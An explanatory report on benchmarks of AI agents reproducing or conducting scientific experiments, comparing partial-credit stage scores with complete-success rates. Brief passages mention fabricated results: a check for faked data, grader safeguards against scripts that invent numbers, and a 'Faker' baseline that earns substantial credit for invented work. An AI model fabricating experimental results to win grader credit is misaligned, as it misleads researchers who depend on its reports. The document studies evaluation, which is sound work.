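Suppose an agent passes each of the four stages on 20% of tasks, and the stages are independent, meaning that passing one doesn't change the agent's chance of passing another. The complete-experiment rate is then the product of the four pass rates: 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0016, or 0.16%, which is one complete experiment in 625 attempts.

Real stages are unlikely to be independent, since each uses the output of the one before. A more general formula allows for this:

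P(all) = P(D) × P(I given D) × P(E given D and I) × P(C given D, I and E)

D, I, E and C stand for passing design, implementation, execution and conclusion. "P(I given D)" is the implementation pass rate among attempts that passed design. This formula always holds. The product rule is the special case in which passing the earlier stages doesn't change the pass rates of the later ones.

Without these conditional rates, the stage pass rates only set limits on the complete-experiment rate. It can't exceed the lowest stage pass rate, because a complete experiment must pass every stage. The two rates are equal if every attempt that passes the stage with the lowest pass rate also passes the others.

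The complete-experiment rate is at its minimum when no attempt fails more than one stage. It then equals 100% minus the sum of the stages' failure rates. For *k* stages, this is the sum of the pass rates minus (*k* − 1) × 100%, or zero if the result is negative. The table shows both limits for four stages with equal pass rates.

| Pass rate on each stage | Lowest possible complete rate | Rate if independent | Highest possible complete rate |
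|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 0.16% | 20% |
| 50% | 0% | 6.3% | 50% |
| 75% | 0% | 31.6% | 75% |
| 90% | 60% | 65.6% | 90% |
| 95% | 80% | 81.5% | 95% |

We can infer very little about a weak agent's complete-experiment rate from its stage scores, because the range of possible rates is so wide. o3-mini's rate could be anywhere from zero to 15%, its execution score, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's could be anywhere from zero to 13.4%, its conclusion score. For a strong agent, the range is narrower, and the product of the stage scores can't be far above the true rate.

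A joint score for two stages tightens the upper limit on the complete-experiment rate. o3-mini's I·E score, which covers implementation and execution together, was 2.9%, so no more than 2.9% of its checked attempts could be complete. Nova Pro's I·E score was zero in both scaffolds, so its complete-experiment rate was also zero, however good its designs and conclusions were.

### Multiplying EXP-Bench's scores

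For o3-mini in OpenHands, the design, implementation and conclusion scores multiply to 0.184 × 0.203 × 0.210 = 0.0078, or 0.78%. Including the execution score of 15.0% reduces this to 0.12%. The table compares these products with the observed rates.

| Model | Product of D, I and C | Observed (All) | Product with E | Observed (All·E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.78% | 1.4% | 0.12% | 0.5% |
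| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.75% | 0.7% | 0.25% | 0.4% |

The same calculation for all seven pairings of model and scaffold predicts 1.3 complete experiments among the 1,414 checked attempts, and Kon and colleagues found three. If each pairing had about 430 graded tasks, the products of the stage scores before the execution check predict about 12 attempts with full marks from the judge, compared with the nine that received them.

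This comparison is rough because the product rule needs pass rates, while EXP-Bench's design and implementation scores are averages that include partial credit. The products above are therefore probably too high, and the observed rates would look better against predictions based on true pass rates.

The two best agents completed whole experiments at least as often as the product of their stage scores predicts. If combining the stages made the work harder, they should have completed fewer. A complete-experiment rate of 0.5% is therefore not, by itself, evidence that combining the stages adds difficulty.

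Comparing the product of EXP-Bench's stage scores with the observed complete-experiment rate can't rule out an added difficulty from doing all the stages together. The stage scores come from attempts at the whole experiment, so they already include any such effect. For example, an agent might write worse code because it spent too long on the plan. That would lower its implementation score, and the product would fall along with the observed rate. Detecting this kind of difficulty requires testing each stage on its own.

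### How uncertain the observed rates are

Two successes in 420 attempts are compatible with a wide range of underlying rates, so the table gives exact 95% binomial intervals. These exclude any rate that would produce a count at least as high as the observed one, or at least as low, less than 2.5% of the time.

| Scaffold and model | Complete experiments | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, o3-mini | 2 of 420 | 0.06–1.7% |
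| OpenHands, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 of 235 | 0.01–2.3% |
| OpenHands, Nova Pro | 0 of 56 | 0–6.4% |
| OpenHands, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 of 237 | 0–1.5% |
| OpenHands, DeepSeek R1 | 0 of 140 | 0–2.6% |
| IterativeAgent, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 of 111 | 0–3.3% |
| IterativeAgent, Nova Pro | 0 of 215 | 0–1.7% |
| All seven | 3 of 1,414 | 0.04–0.6% |

All the intervals overlap. Nova Pro in OpenHands has the highest upper limit only because the execution program checked so few of its attempts.

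The products for o3-mini and Sonnet (0.12% and 0.25%) are inside their intervals. o3-mini's observed rate is four times its product, but this could easily be luck, because an agent with a true rate of 0.12% would complete two or more of 420 experiments about 9% of the time.

Even these intervals are probably too narrow. The binomial calculation treats every attempt as independent, but tasks from the same paper share a code repository. An agent that can't install one paper's software may fail all of that paper's tasks.

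### From stages to criteria

The product rule fails badly when applied to individual criteria. An average EXP-Bench task has about 28 criteria. If they were independent, an agent that met each one 95% of the time would meet all 28 on only 24% of tasks (0.95^28). To meet all 28 on half of tasks, it would need to meet each one about 97.6% of the time.

The best stage score in EXP-Bench was 35%. If criteria were independent, an agent that met each one 35% of the time would get full marks on about one in six trillion tasks. Even with only ten criteria per task, it would do so on only about one in 36,000. Yet the judge gave full marks to six of o3-mini's attempts, although the agent met only about a fifth of the criteria on average. Under independence, an agent would have to meet each criterion about 83% of the time to reach a complete rate of even 0.5%.

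The criteria an agent meets must therefore cluster in certain attempts, partly because meeting one criterion often involves meeting others. In the task on HEAL, the system for pooling vehicles' sensor data, the requirements include loading the model's settings, loading the model, running it on each batch of data and calculating its precision. A script that calculates the precision has usually done the other three.

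A single failure can also make an agent miss many criteria. Kon and colleagues sorted the agents' errors into types. In 13.1% of the design errors, the agent omitted the experiment's variables entirely, and in another 1.3% it returned an error message instead of a design. Attempts like these score zero on every design criterion, which lowers the average without affecting the attempts that went well.

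### Clustering by difficulty

Differences in difficulty between tasks can produce clustering even if the stages have no effect on each other. Suppose half of a benchmark's tasks are easy, with a 36% pass rate on each of four independent stages, and the other half are hard, with a 4% pass rate. Every stage score is 20%, so the product rule gives a complete-experiment rate of 0.16%. But the agent completes 1.7% of the easy tasks and almost none of the hard ones, so the actual rate is 0.84%, about five times as high.

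Clustering can therefore hide the difficulty of combining stages. If combining the stages made complete success five times rarer in this example, the observed rate would fall to about 0.16% and match the product. Someone who looked only at the averages would conclude that the stages were independent and that combining them added no difficulty.

*PaperRepro* (2026) describes an agent that checks whether the results of social-science papers can be reproduced, and reports results for 112 papers at three levels of difficulty. From the easiest level to the hardest, accuracy fell from 75.0% to 33.3%, and executability, which measures whether the code runs, fell from 86.4% to 47.4%. Multiplying the two overall scores gives an estimated 34% of papers that would succeed on both measures, while multiplying within each level and then averaging gives 37%. The difference is small because there are only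 two scores and both are fairly high, but it grows quickly with more stages and lower pass rates.

EXP-Bench doesn't sort its tasks by difficulty, but its 17 research fields are a crude substitute. From o3-mini's overall averages, the product rule predicts 3.4 attempts with full marks for design and implementation and a correct conclusion. Applying the rule within each field and adding the results raises the prediction to 5.1, and the judge found six. For Sonnet, the prediction rises from 3.2 to 4.6, but the judge found three. These counts are too small to show which prediction is better, but the change in the predictions shows that difficulty makes a noticeable difference even with this coarse grouping.

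All six of o3-mini's fully correct attempts were in fields where its design, implementation and conclusion scores were each above its own average. Those fields contain about 42% of the tasks. The fields of the three complete experiments are much weaker evidence, because three successes can fall in at most three fields.

Good designs and correct conclusions also occurred together more often than the product rule predicts. For the mix of agents in the checked attempts, multiplying the two scores gives about 2.1%, or 30 attempts. In Kon and colleagues' step-by-step analysis, 3.7%, or about 52, passed both and had also passed the check for faked data. Easy tasks are one likely reason. Another is that the LLM judge grades the design and conclusion in a single response, so a high grade for one could raise the grade for the other. The checked attempts may also have been better than average.

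### Why complete success can rise late and suddenly

The product rule also affects how progress looks over time. The table shows what would happen on a benchmark of 461 tasks if an agent's pass rate on each of four independent stages rose in equal steps.

| Pass rate on each stage | Complete-experiment rate | Expected complete experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.16% | 0.7 |
| 40% | 2.6% | 12 |
| 60% | 13% | 60 |
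| 80% | 41% | 189 |
| 100% | 100% | 461 |

The first 20-point improvement adds about 11 complete experiments, and the last adds 272. A graph of complete experiments would stay near the bottom for a long time and then climb steeply, even though the agent improved steadily on every stage.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), used this argument to question "emergent abilities", skills that seem to appear suddenly once a language model reaches a certain size. In their simplest example, arithmetic, a model that gets each digit right with probability *p* gets a whole answer of *L* digits right with probability of about *p* to the power *L*. A steady rise in *p* then looks like a sudden gain in whole-answer accuracy, especially for long answers. The formula assumes that errors on different digits are independent, which they acknowledge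 is untrue but find accurate enough to reproduce the pattern.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the choice of metric can make an ability seem to appear suddenly. It had OpenAI's GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. The ability seemed to appear suddenly in the largest models when only exact answers counted, but performance improved smoothly with model size when the same answers were scored by the number of wrong digits. The paper also produced a seemingly sudden ability in image classifiers by giving credit only if a network classified every image in a set correctly. EXP-Bench's complete-experiment rate likewise gives credit only if every stage of an experiment is correct.

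Small test sets can make the rise look even more sudden. A test with *n* questions can't register a success rate between zero and 1/*n*, so a low but real rate may appear as zero. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more arithmetic questions, even the smallest GPT-3 models showed some ability. With o3-mini's 420 checked attempts, the smallest nonzero rate that could be measured is 0.24%, twice what the product rule predicts. The zeros in EXP-Bench's table may hide small differences between agents.

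This argument is disputed. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), which made the original case for emergence, had already checked three text-generation tasks with metrics that give partial credit and still found sudden gains. Schaeffer and colleagues respond that two of those metrics, BLEU and ROUGE, also change sharply when a model's error rate changes slightly. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, questions whether counting wrong digits is a sensible way to measure arithmetic. For example, an answer with only its first digit wrong gets most of the credit but may be off by thousands.

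A stronger objection is that a smooth score may improve without any gain in the skill it is supposed to measure. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) makes this point about the Brier score, which measures the squared error of a model's probabilities, so lower is better. With four equally common answer options, a model that ignores the question and always puts all its confidence in the same option has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that ignores the question but spreads its confidence evenly scores 0.75, which is much better, though neither has any skill at the task. The same paper reports that some abilities appear only once training loss (the average error in predicting text) falls below a threshold, even under continuous metrics.

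The objection applies to experiment benchmarks too. An agent could raise its design score by copying more of the variables from its instructions, without getting better at planning experiments. Rising stage scores would then be a poor guide to when agents will complete whole experiments. Schaeffer and colleagues don't claim that every sudden gain is an artefact of measurement, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a more recent survey, still describes the question as contested.

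Clustering also affects how late and how steeply the complete-experiment rate rises. If tasks have 28 independent criteria, an agent that passes each criterion 80% of the time completes 0.2% of tasks. At 90% it completes 5%, and at 99% it completes 75%. But an agent might improve by mastering one kind of task at a time, passing every stage on those tasks and failing the rest. Its complete-experiment rate would then rise in step with its stage scores. Clustering is strong in EXP-Bench, so the steep curve for 28 independent criteria is a poor forecast of how complete-experiment rates will rise there.

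### What benchmarks need to publish

Studies of simpler skills show how to test whether combining tasks adds difficulty. *Compositional Hardness of Code in Large Language Models* (2024) gave language models pairs of coding problems, both separately and combined into one, and counted the samples needed for a correct solution. If combining the problems had added no difficulty, the combined problem would have needed the product of the two separate sample counts. Most combined problems needed at least five times that many, and some needed up to 20 times. The product already accounts for having to solve both parts, so the extra samples reflect difficulty added by combining them.

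*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) makes a similar comparison for pairs of text operations, such as two changes to a string of eight digits. It counts two skills as interfering only if, in at least two of three repetitions, the model's accuracy at applying both falls below the product of its accuracies on each alone by more than chance would explain.

Such comparisons can go wrong if a benchmark gives each agent several attempts. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) divides accuracy on a combined problem by the product of the separate accuracies, so that a ratio below 1 indicates a loss. It shows that the ratio can fall well below 1 even when the parts don't interact. Suppose an agent passes design on 2% of attempts and implementation on 2%, independently, and has three attempts at each task. It passes each stage at least once on about 5.9% of tasks, and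 these rates multiply to 0.35%. But it passes both in the same attempt on only 0.12% of tasks, about a third of that, because the two successes often come from different attempts, neither of which completes the experiment.

A benchmark would help readers most by publishing a table with one row per attempt, showing the task and whether the attempt passed each stage. Readers could then calculate the complete-experiment rate under any threshold and see whether successes cluster by paper or field. They could also calculate the conditional rates in the general formula. If 20% of all attempts pass implementation but 60% of attempts with a good design do, then good designs and good code tend to occur in the same attempts. PaperBenchX publishes some conditional rates of this kind.

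EXP-Bench's published scores allow only a partial comparison. Of o3-mini's working implementations, 17% were part of complete experiments, compared with the 3.9% that its overall design and conclusion scores would predict. For Sonnet, the figures were 2.9% and 2.1%. These differences suggest that successes at different stages cluster in the same experiments, but they depend on three experiments.

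Even full conditional rates can't show why success at one stage is correlated with success at another. Good designs may lead to good code, or easy tasks may make both more likely. The same problem arises in research on how long AI agents can work without failing. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposed that agents face a constant risk of failure for each minute that a task would take a person. If a task is a chain of equal steps that must all succeed, the product rule implies that the success rate falls exponentially with the task's length. An agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks would then succeed on 80% of tasks that are about 20 minutes long.

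Later analyses, including one by Ord, found that the risk of failure seemed to decline as a task went on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that one pass over many tasks can't establish this. Agents tend to fail early on hard tasks, so the tasks they are still working on later are mostly easier ones. The average risk would therefore fall even if the risk within each task stayed constant. Repeated runs of the same task can separate the two explanations.

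Repeated runs would help with experiment stages in the same way. Suppose an agent attempts one task 20 times and passes design in ten runs and implementation in ten. If the stages are independent, it should pass both in about five runs. If it passes both in all ten, task difficulty can't be the reason, since the task never changed. Either better plans led to better code, or something else that varied between runs, such as stopping early, affected both stages. If it never passes both in the same run, doing one stage well may be leaving too little time for the other.

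A few benchmarks publish scores from repeated runs. Starace and colleagues list the score of each run on each of PaperBench's 20 papers. Most agents' scores varied widely between runs on the same paper, so Starace and colleagues recommend that others also run each agent several times. But these are overall scores, and a benchmark would have to publish each stage's result for every run to show how the stages interact.

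## Later benchmarks that report partial and complete success

Benchmarks from 2026 tested much stronger models than EXP-Bench did, but the best agents still scored far higher on partial credit than on complete success. However, complete success rates are no longer always close to zero. On two benchmarks with more than 90 tasks each, the best agents completed 14% and 21%.

The gap between partial and complete success is smaller as a ratio on the two newer benchmarks than in EXP-Bench, but larger in percentage points. In EXP-Bench, o3-mini's stage scores were roughly 30 to 40 times its complete-experiment rate and about 15 to 20 percentage points above it. On the two newer benchmarks, the best agents' partial scores were about four times their complete rates and 45 and 67 percentage points above them.

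### No complete reproductions in physics

*PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can reproduce the numerical results of 30 published physics papers. The papers cover 11 subfields, such as nuclear physics and quantum optics, and their main results depend on simulations or other substantial computation. The agent receives the full text of the paper and a description of the files it should produce. It must write all the code itself within a time limit of 13 minutes to six hours, depending on the task.

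Physicists at Peking University reproduced every paper before adding it to the benchmark, and another expert checked each reproduction, so each task is known to be possible for a specialist. The physicists' code and data form the reference solution. In EXP-Bench, language models did most of this preparation and people checked it.

Once a run ends, a second agent compares the work with the reference solution and grades four things:

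- methodology: whether the agent identified the right formulas, algorithms and physical quantities.
- code: whether its program carries out the paper's procedure.
- data accuracy: how closely its numbers match the reference data. The permitted error varies by task and is larger for simulations that use random numbers.
- completeness: whether it produced all the required files, with real content in them.

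The overall score is a weighted sum of the four. The best agent, GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, scored 34%, which breaks down as follows.

| Part of the work | Weight | Score | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methodology | 0.05 | 78 | 3.9 |
| Code | 0.30 | 43 | 12.9 |
| Data accuracy | 0.60 | 21 | 12.6 |
| Completeness | 0.05 | 92 | 4.6 |
| Overall | 1.00 | | 34.0 |

The score depends heavily on the weights. With equal weights, the same work would have scored 58.5%, because the agent was good at describing the method and delivering files. It was much worse at getting the right numbers, which is the point of reproducing a paper.

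The other five pairings of model and scaffold scored between 17.9% and 28.5% overall. They followed the same pattern, with at least 50% on methodology and no more than 16% on data accuracy. One of the five was GPT-5.3-Codex, whose overall score fell to 28.5% in a different scaffold, OpenCode.

Qiu and colleagues count a run as complete only if it scores above 90% on each of the four parts. No agent completed any task in three runs. The data-accuracy scores alone would have kept the completion rate fairly low. If GPT-5.3-Codex averaged 21% on data accuracy, at most 23% of its runs can have scored above 90% on that part.

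Thirty tasks are too few to show that an agent's true rate is close to zero, because an agent that could reproduce one physics paper in 20 might easily have scored zero. If each task counts once, the 95% interval (calculated as for EXP-Bench) runs from zero to 11.6%. If all 90 of an agent's runs were independent, the upper limit would fall to 4.0%. But runs on the same paper share its difficulty, so the appropriate limit is between the two.

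### Complete reproductions of a few papers

Agents did complete some experiments in PaperBenchX, which tested newer models and gave them more time. Each of its 93 tasks centres on one claim from a published paper, in a field such as antenna design, photonics, chemistry or robotics. The agent has to use the field's own software, such as the commercial simulator Ansys HFSS for antennas or, for some materials tasks, Quantum ESPRESSO, which calculates material properties from quantum mechanics. The time limits range from 4 to 72 hours, with a median of 7 hours, compared with 40 minutes in EXP-Bench.

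The agent submits a package containing a script that runs the whole workflow. The grader deletes all the results the agent produced, restores the package in a fresh container with no internet access, and runs the script. Only files that this clean replay regenerates can earn credit.

Unlike in EXP-Bench, an agent therefore gets credit for a correct conclusion only if its own workflow produces the evidence. A results file that the agent made up is removed before grading, but the judge still has to catch any script that writes invented numbers.

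Wu and colleagues use GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, with ordinary programs to check things like units and numerical tolerances. The 3,168 criteria, about 34 per task, are divided into three stages. Modelling covers the scientific set-up, including assumptions and parameters. Execution covers whether the software ran properly and the calculation converged (settled on a stable answer). Validation covers whether the analysed results support the paper's claim.

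The table shows the results for all ten models. The two GPT models ran in Codex and the others in Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold. The scores are percentages, and the last column counts the tasks on which the weighted total exceeded 90%.

| Model | Partial score | Modelling | Execution | Validation | Complete tasks (of 93) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.1 | 72.7 | 69.4 | 52.8 | 13 |
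| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.2 | 71.0 | 69.9 | 51.1 | 12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 58.0 | 72.1 | 69.0 | 50.4 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.1 | 69.9 | 71.2 | 45.3 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.5 | 67.0 | 67.2 | 47.8 | 7 |
| Kimi K3 | 49.2 | 62.4 | 60.7 | 42.3 | 7 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 46.8 | 64.4 | 61.0 | 41.7 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 45.5 | 59.9 | 57.5 | 41.1 | 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 40.8 | 51.1 | 51.9 | 37.1 | 7 |
| HY3 | 27.5 | 36.8 | 40.6 | 19.7 | 2 |

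GPT-6 Astra had the highest partial score, 59.08%, and the highest complete rate, 13.98% (13 of 93 tasks). The 95% interval for the complete rate is 7.7 to 22.7%, so its lead over the next few models could be luck. Fable 5.1 refused 11 tasks and Fable 5 refused 13, and their scores on those tasks come from attempts by Opus 5.

Partial scores predicted complete success poorly for models in the middle of the table. GLM-5.3 completed as many tasks as Opus 5, although its partial score was almost 12 points lower.

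Validation was the weakest stage for every model. It also seems to have most of the weight in the partial score, since GPT-6 Astra's partial score is much closer to its validation score than to its modelling or execution score. This helps explain why attempts that did well in the earlier stages were so often incomplete. In 304 of the 930 attempts, the agent scored at least 80% on both modelling and execution. Only 53 of those attempts (17.4%) were complete, and their average validation score was 58.4%.

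Good modelling and execution still made a difference. Among the other 626 attempts, only 27 (4.3%) were complete.

The 80 complete attempts were on only 22 of the 93 tasks. If each model's successes had been spread over the tasks at random, about 55 tasks would have had at least one. Only one or two models completed each of eleven of the 22 tasks, while five or six of the ten models, on average, completed each of the other eleven. Success therefore depended strongly on the difficulty of the task, and GPT-6 Astra's complete rate of 14% doesn't mean that it had a 14% chance on every paper.

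### How much the threshold matters

PaperBenchX and PRBench both set their threshold for complete success at 90%, but PaperBenchX's is more lenient because it applies to a weighted total. With PRBench's weights, an attempt with no marks for methodology and full marks for everything else would total 95%, which would count as complete under PaperBenchX's rule but not under PRBench's.

Of PaperBenchX's 80 complete attempts, 27 were outside the group of 304 and scored below 80% on modelling, execution or both. A rule requiring 90% on every stage would have excluded all 27, leaving at most 53 complete attempts out of 930 (5.7%) instead of 80 (8.6%).

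Some of PRBench's runs may have had a weighted total above 90% despite falling short on one part, and its average scores don't rule this out. But data accuracy carries 60% of the weight, so even with full marks elsewhere, a run would need more than 83% on data accuracy to total above 90%. Judging runs by their weighted total, the more lenient rule, would therefore probably have added few successes.

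### High partial scores with few finished tasks

The gap in percentage points is larger still on some benchmarks of research work that don't ask the agent to replicate a paper. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025), a suite of tests for scientific agents, includes two of these, E2E-Bench and E2E-Bench-Hard. Each has 40 test tasks in AI and language processing. The agent receives a research idea, then plans the experiment, writes the code, runs it and reports the findings. A language model generated the ideas from highly cited papers, and experts reviewed them. The ideas for E2E-Bench were also simplified before review.

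There is no published answer to compare against, so the judge checks whether the agent carried out each step a proper investigation needs, such as building a baseline or testing whether a difference is statistically significant. It looks for evidence in the report, the code and the output files. The partial score is the average share of required steps the agent completed.

The best agent in 2025 was Asta Panda, which Bragg and colleagues built for research tasks and ran with Claude Sonnet 4. It completed 70.5% of the steps on E2E-Bench and 68.2% on E2E-Bench-Hard, but it completed every step on only 1% of tasks. Bragg and colleagues point out that an agent with a 70% success rate on each of ten steps would complete about 3% of tasks.

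Even the partial scores overstate how much research some agents did. A baseline named Faker, evidently meant to show how much credit invented work can earn, scored 39.2% on E2E-Bench for about three cents per task, while GPT-5 in a simple general-purpose scaffold scored 30.0%.

A newer agent has done better on the harder set. In *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) report that their own system, Qiushi Engine, running a preview of DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 81.6% on average and completed four of the 40 tasks. They also report that Asta Panda completed about 3% of the same tasks. This is consistent with Bragg and colleagues' figure of 1% if Panda completed one task in total, which would be 2.5% of the harder set and 1.25% of both sets together.

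Qiushi Engine met 416 of 507 requirements (82.1%), an average of about ten out of 13 per task. If its successes on different requirements had been independent, it would have completed about 8% of tasks, close to the 10% it did complete. Its failures were therefore spread widely across the tasks, whereas in EXP-Bench the criteria that agents met were concentrated in certain attempts.

In many cases, the agent ran the main experiment but left out some of the supporting work. On 16 tasks, it missed a requirement to repeat the experiment or to analyse the results statistically. In one attempt, the agent implemented the method, ran the benchmark and took all the required measurements, but scored 13 out of 15 because it didn't repeat the runs or combine their results.

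Eight of the incomplete attempts scored at least 90%. With a threshold like PaperBenchX's, Li and colleagues could have reported a complete rate of up to 30% for the same attempts.

Completing a task on this benchmark also doesn't mean that the experiment produced a useful method. One of Qiushi Engine's four complete tasks was to build a system that recognizes emotions in dialogue. The system's F1 score for classifying emotions never exceeded 0.066 out of 1. The agent reported this honestly, and the attempt earned full marks because the requirements cover the research steps, not the quality of the result. Replication benchmarks, by contrast, usually also require the agent to reach the published result.

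*FrontierChallenge* (Su, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the 97 scientific workflows mentioned earlier, of which the best agents finished 20. The agent receives fixed data, a goal and a list of files to produce. One task supplies 18 microscope images of cells closing a wound. The agent has to outline the gap in each image, calculate how fast the cells moved, compare two groups statistically, and deliver a script, two tables, two plots and a report.

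Each task has its own grader, which returns a score from 0 to 100. A task counts as complete only if it scores 99.9 or above. GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex averaged 87.9 and Grok 4.6 in Claude Code averaged 86.6, and each completed 20.6% of the tasks. Sol completed 39.1% of the tasks rated medium and 14.9% of those rated hard.

The results by field show that an average score can be a poor guide to complete success. In quantum chemistry, Sol averaged 91.7 and completed 55% of the 20 tasks. In electrochemistry and environmental science, it averaged 91.8 and completed none of the six tasks. Six tasks is a small sample, but an agent with a true completion rate of 55% would complete none of them less than 1% of the time. No other agent completed any of the six.

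The grading method may account for part of the difference. In electrochemistry and environmental science, 85% of failed attempts had lost marks on criteria that the LLM judge assessed, compared with 43% in quantum chemistry. The judge grades these criteria three times, and the grader averages the results. If the judge withholds a single point in one of the three rounds, an otherwise perfect total falls to about 99.7 and the task is incomplete. Slight inconsistency in the judge's grading can therefore prevent a complete success while hardly changing the average score.

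### Benchmarks with only one of the two scores

*SA-Bench* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) covers machine learning, as EXP-Bench does, and reports a partial score but no rate of complete success. Agents wrote code from 30 papers published at three leading conferences in 2025. An LLM judge read the code without running it and checked it against 1,491 claims taken from the papers, about 50 per paper. A claim might be the value of a learning rate, a formula, a baseline that the experiment needs, or the order of two steps.

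The judge gives full credit for a faithful implementation, partial credit for one with omissions or substitutions, and no credit if the code is missing or contradicts the paper. In a check of 200 claims, it agreed with a human grader on about 87%.

The best combination of model and scaffold, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with PaperCoder, scored 0.301 out of 1. It scored highest on numerical settings (0.470), which an agent can often copy from the paper, and lowest on the experimental protocol (0.209), where a single claim may require a whole dataset, baseline or evaluation procedure.

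This score is lower than the 35.0% that the much older Claude 3.7 Sonnet earned for implementation in EXP-Bench. The gap doesn't show that newer models write worse research code, because EXP-Bench gives the agent most of the original repository and detailed instructions for the missing scripts, while SA-Bench gives it only the paper. The only other models Hu and colleagues tested were DeepSeek V4 Pro and two older models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o, so the result is also a poor guide to how the strongest models of late 2026 would perform.

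By contrast, the headline score of *FrontierPhysics*, published in November 2026, gives no partial credit. For the benchmark, 42 physicists turned their own research into 56 tasks. The agent reviews the literature, plans and carries out the research, and writes a manuscript. It passes only if its work satisfies every automatic test and every criterion that the physicists marked as essential. The highest pass rate among 26 combinations of model and settings was 27.4% (46 of 168 runs).

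That is far above PRBench's zero, even though the tasks require research and not just reproducing a known result. The models are newer, but the rules also differ, since FrontierPhysics lets an agent miss nonessential criteria, whereas PRBench requires a high score on every part.

### Why the results do not form a trend

The table gives the best published result from each benchmark, with two for E2E-Bench-Hard. Where a benchmark has scores for both partial and complete success, they come from the same agent.

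| Benchmark | Agent | Partial score | Complete rate | Requirement for complete success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXP-Bench (2025) | o3-mini | 15–21% per stage | 0.5% | Full marks for design and implementation, correct conclusion, code that runs |
| E2E-Bench-Hard (2025) | Asta Panda | 68.2% | about 3% | Every required step |
| PRBench (2026) | GPT-5.3-Codex | 34.0% | 0% | Above 90% on each of four parts |
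| SA-Bench (2026) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.1% | not reported | – |
| FrontierChallenge (2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.9% | 20.6% | At least 99.9 out of 100 |
| E2E-Bench-Hard (2026) | Qiushi Engine | 81.6% | 10% | Every required step |
| PaperBenchX (2026) | GPT-6 Astra | 59.1% | 14.0% | Weighted total above 90% |
| FrontierPhysics (2026) | best of 26 pairings | not reported | 27.4% | Every automatic test and essential criterion |

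The complete rates are mostly higher in the later rows, probably in part because the models improved. The table can't show how much better models contributed, because the benchmarks changed too. EXP-Bench supplies most of the code, PRBench supplies none, and FrontierChallenge supplies the data and a list of files to deliver. The fields range from machine learning to electrochemistry, and one agent's complete rate on FrontierChallenge varied by 55 points between fields. The thresholds also differ, and they don't become steadily stricter or more lenient over time.

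The partial scores are also hard to compare because they measure different things. In SA-Bench, a score of 30% is based on a judge reading the code without running it. PRBench's 34% depends mainly on whether the agent's numbers were right, and E2E-Bench's 68% depends on how many steps the agent carried out.

Measuring progress requires different models to attempt the same tasks under the same rules. E2E-Bench-Hard comes closest to this, and the number of tasks completed on it rose from about one to four. But Li and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge, which didn't exist when Bragg and colleagues ran their tests. The counts are also small enough that both results could come from agents with the same underlying success rate. The 95% interval is 0.06 to 13% for one success in 40 and 2.8 to 24% for four.

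## How errors pass from one stage to the next

A fault at one stage of an experiment can spoil competent work at later stages. In the invented comparison of the optimizers Adam and SGD, if the training script crashes because a library is missing, there are no accuracies, and the agent can see that something is wrong. If the script instead ignores the setting that selects the optimizer and uses Adam every time, all the runs finish, the accuracies differ only by chance, and the results file looks normal. An agent that reads the file correctly will then reach the wrong conclusion, that the two optimizers perform equally well, because of a fault in the implementation two stages earlier.

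### Crashes and missing parts

Kon and colleagues (2025) collected 3,238 observations about what went wrong in the agents' attempts and used a language model to group them into 361 types of failure, some of which overlap. The table shows the most common types at each stage.

| Stage | Failure | Share of the stage's failures |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Required variables left out | 19.8% |
| Design | Variables incomplete or misclassified | 16.1% |
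| Design | All variables left out | 13.1% |
| Implementation | Essential components missing | 39.7% |
| Implementation | Evaluation metric incomplete | 2.2% |
| Execution | Environment or dependencies set up wrongly | 29.4% |
| Execution | Errors in scripts or files | 23.8% |
| Execution | Dependency missing | 11.9% |
| Conclusion | Content missing | 26.2% |
| Conclusion | Results misinterpreted | 19.7% |

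These percentages can't be compared between stages. The four highlighted in the paper's introduction (16.1, 39.7, 29.4 and 23.8%) add up to 109%. In the full list, the percentages for design, execution and conclusion add up to about 100% within each stage, so the implementation figures are presumably shares within that stage too.

Kon and colleagues write that the most common problems arose during implementation, and cite the 39.7% figure. That figure depends partly on how finely the model divided the failures, so it doesn't show that implementation failed more often than other stages. The three design types in the table, for example, all concern missing or wrong variables and together make up 49% of design failures.

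Most execution failures were problems with software or files. Some agents' code needed libraries that weren't installed, such as PyTorch, and some tried to load saved models that didn't exist. Some of these errors may have appeared only when the execution check reran the code, so the agents may not have seen them.

A crash is at least easy to notice. In 2.7% of the conclusion failures, the agent submitted an error message as its conclusion, which earns no credit but is clearly not a finding.

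Missing parts are harder to notice. Agents left out training techniques such as label smoothing, which makes a classifier less overconfident, and functions meant to filter out unsuitable data. Code without these parts can still run and produce results, but for a different experiment. A missing comparison can also lead to an unsupported conclusion. One agent claimed that a technique improved a model whose numbers had been compressed to four bits, but it did not properly compare the technique with the same compression alone.

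EXP-Bench's percentages pool failures from all attempts and don't link failures at different stages of the same attempt, so they don't show how often a missing part of the plan led to a missing part of the code.

### Wrong results without an error message

PRBench, the benchmark of 30 physics papers, has clearer examples of faults that don't stop the run. In each case below, reported by Qiu and colleagues, the agent wrote substantial code with a decisive mistake.

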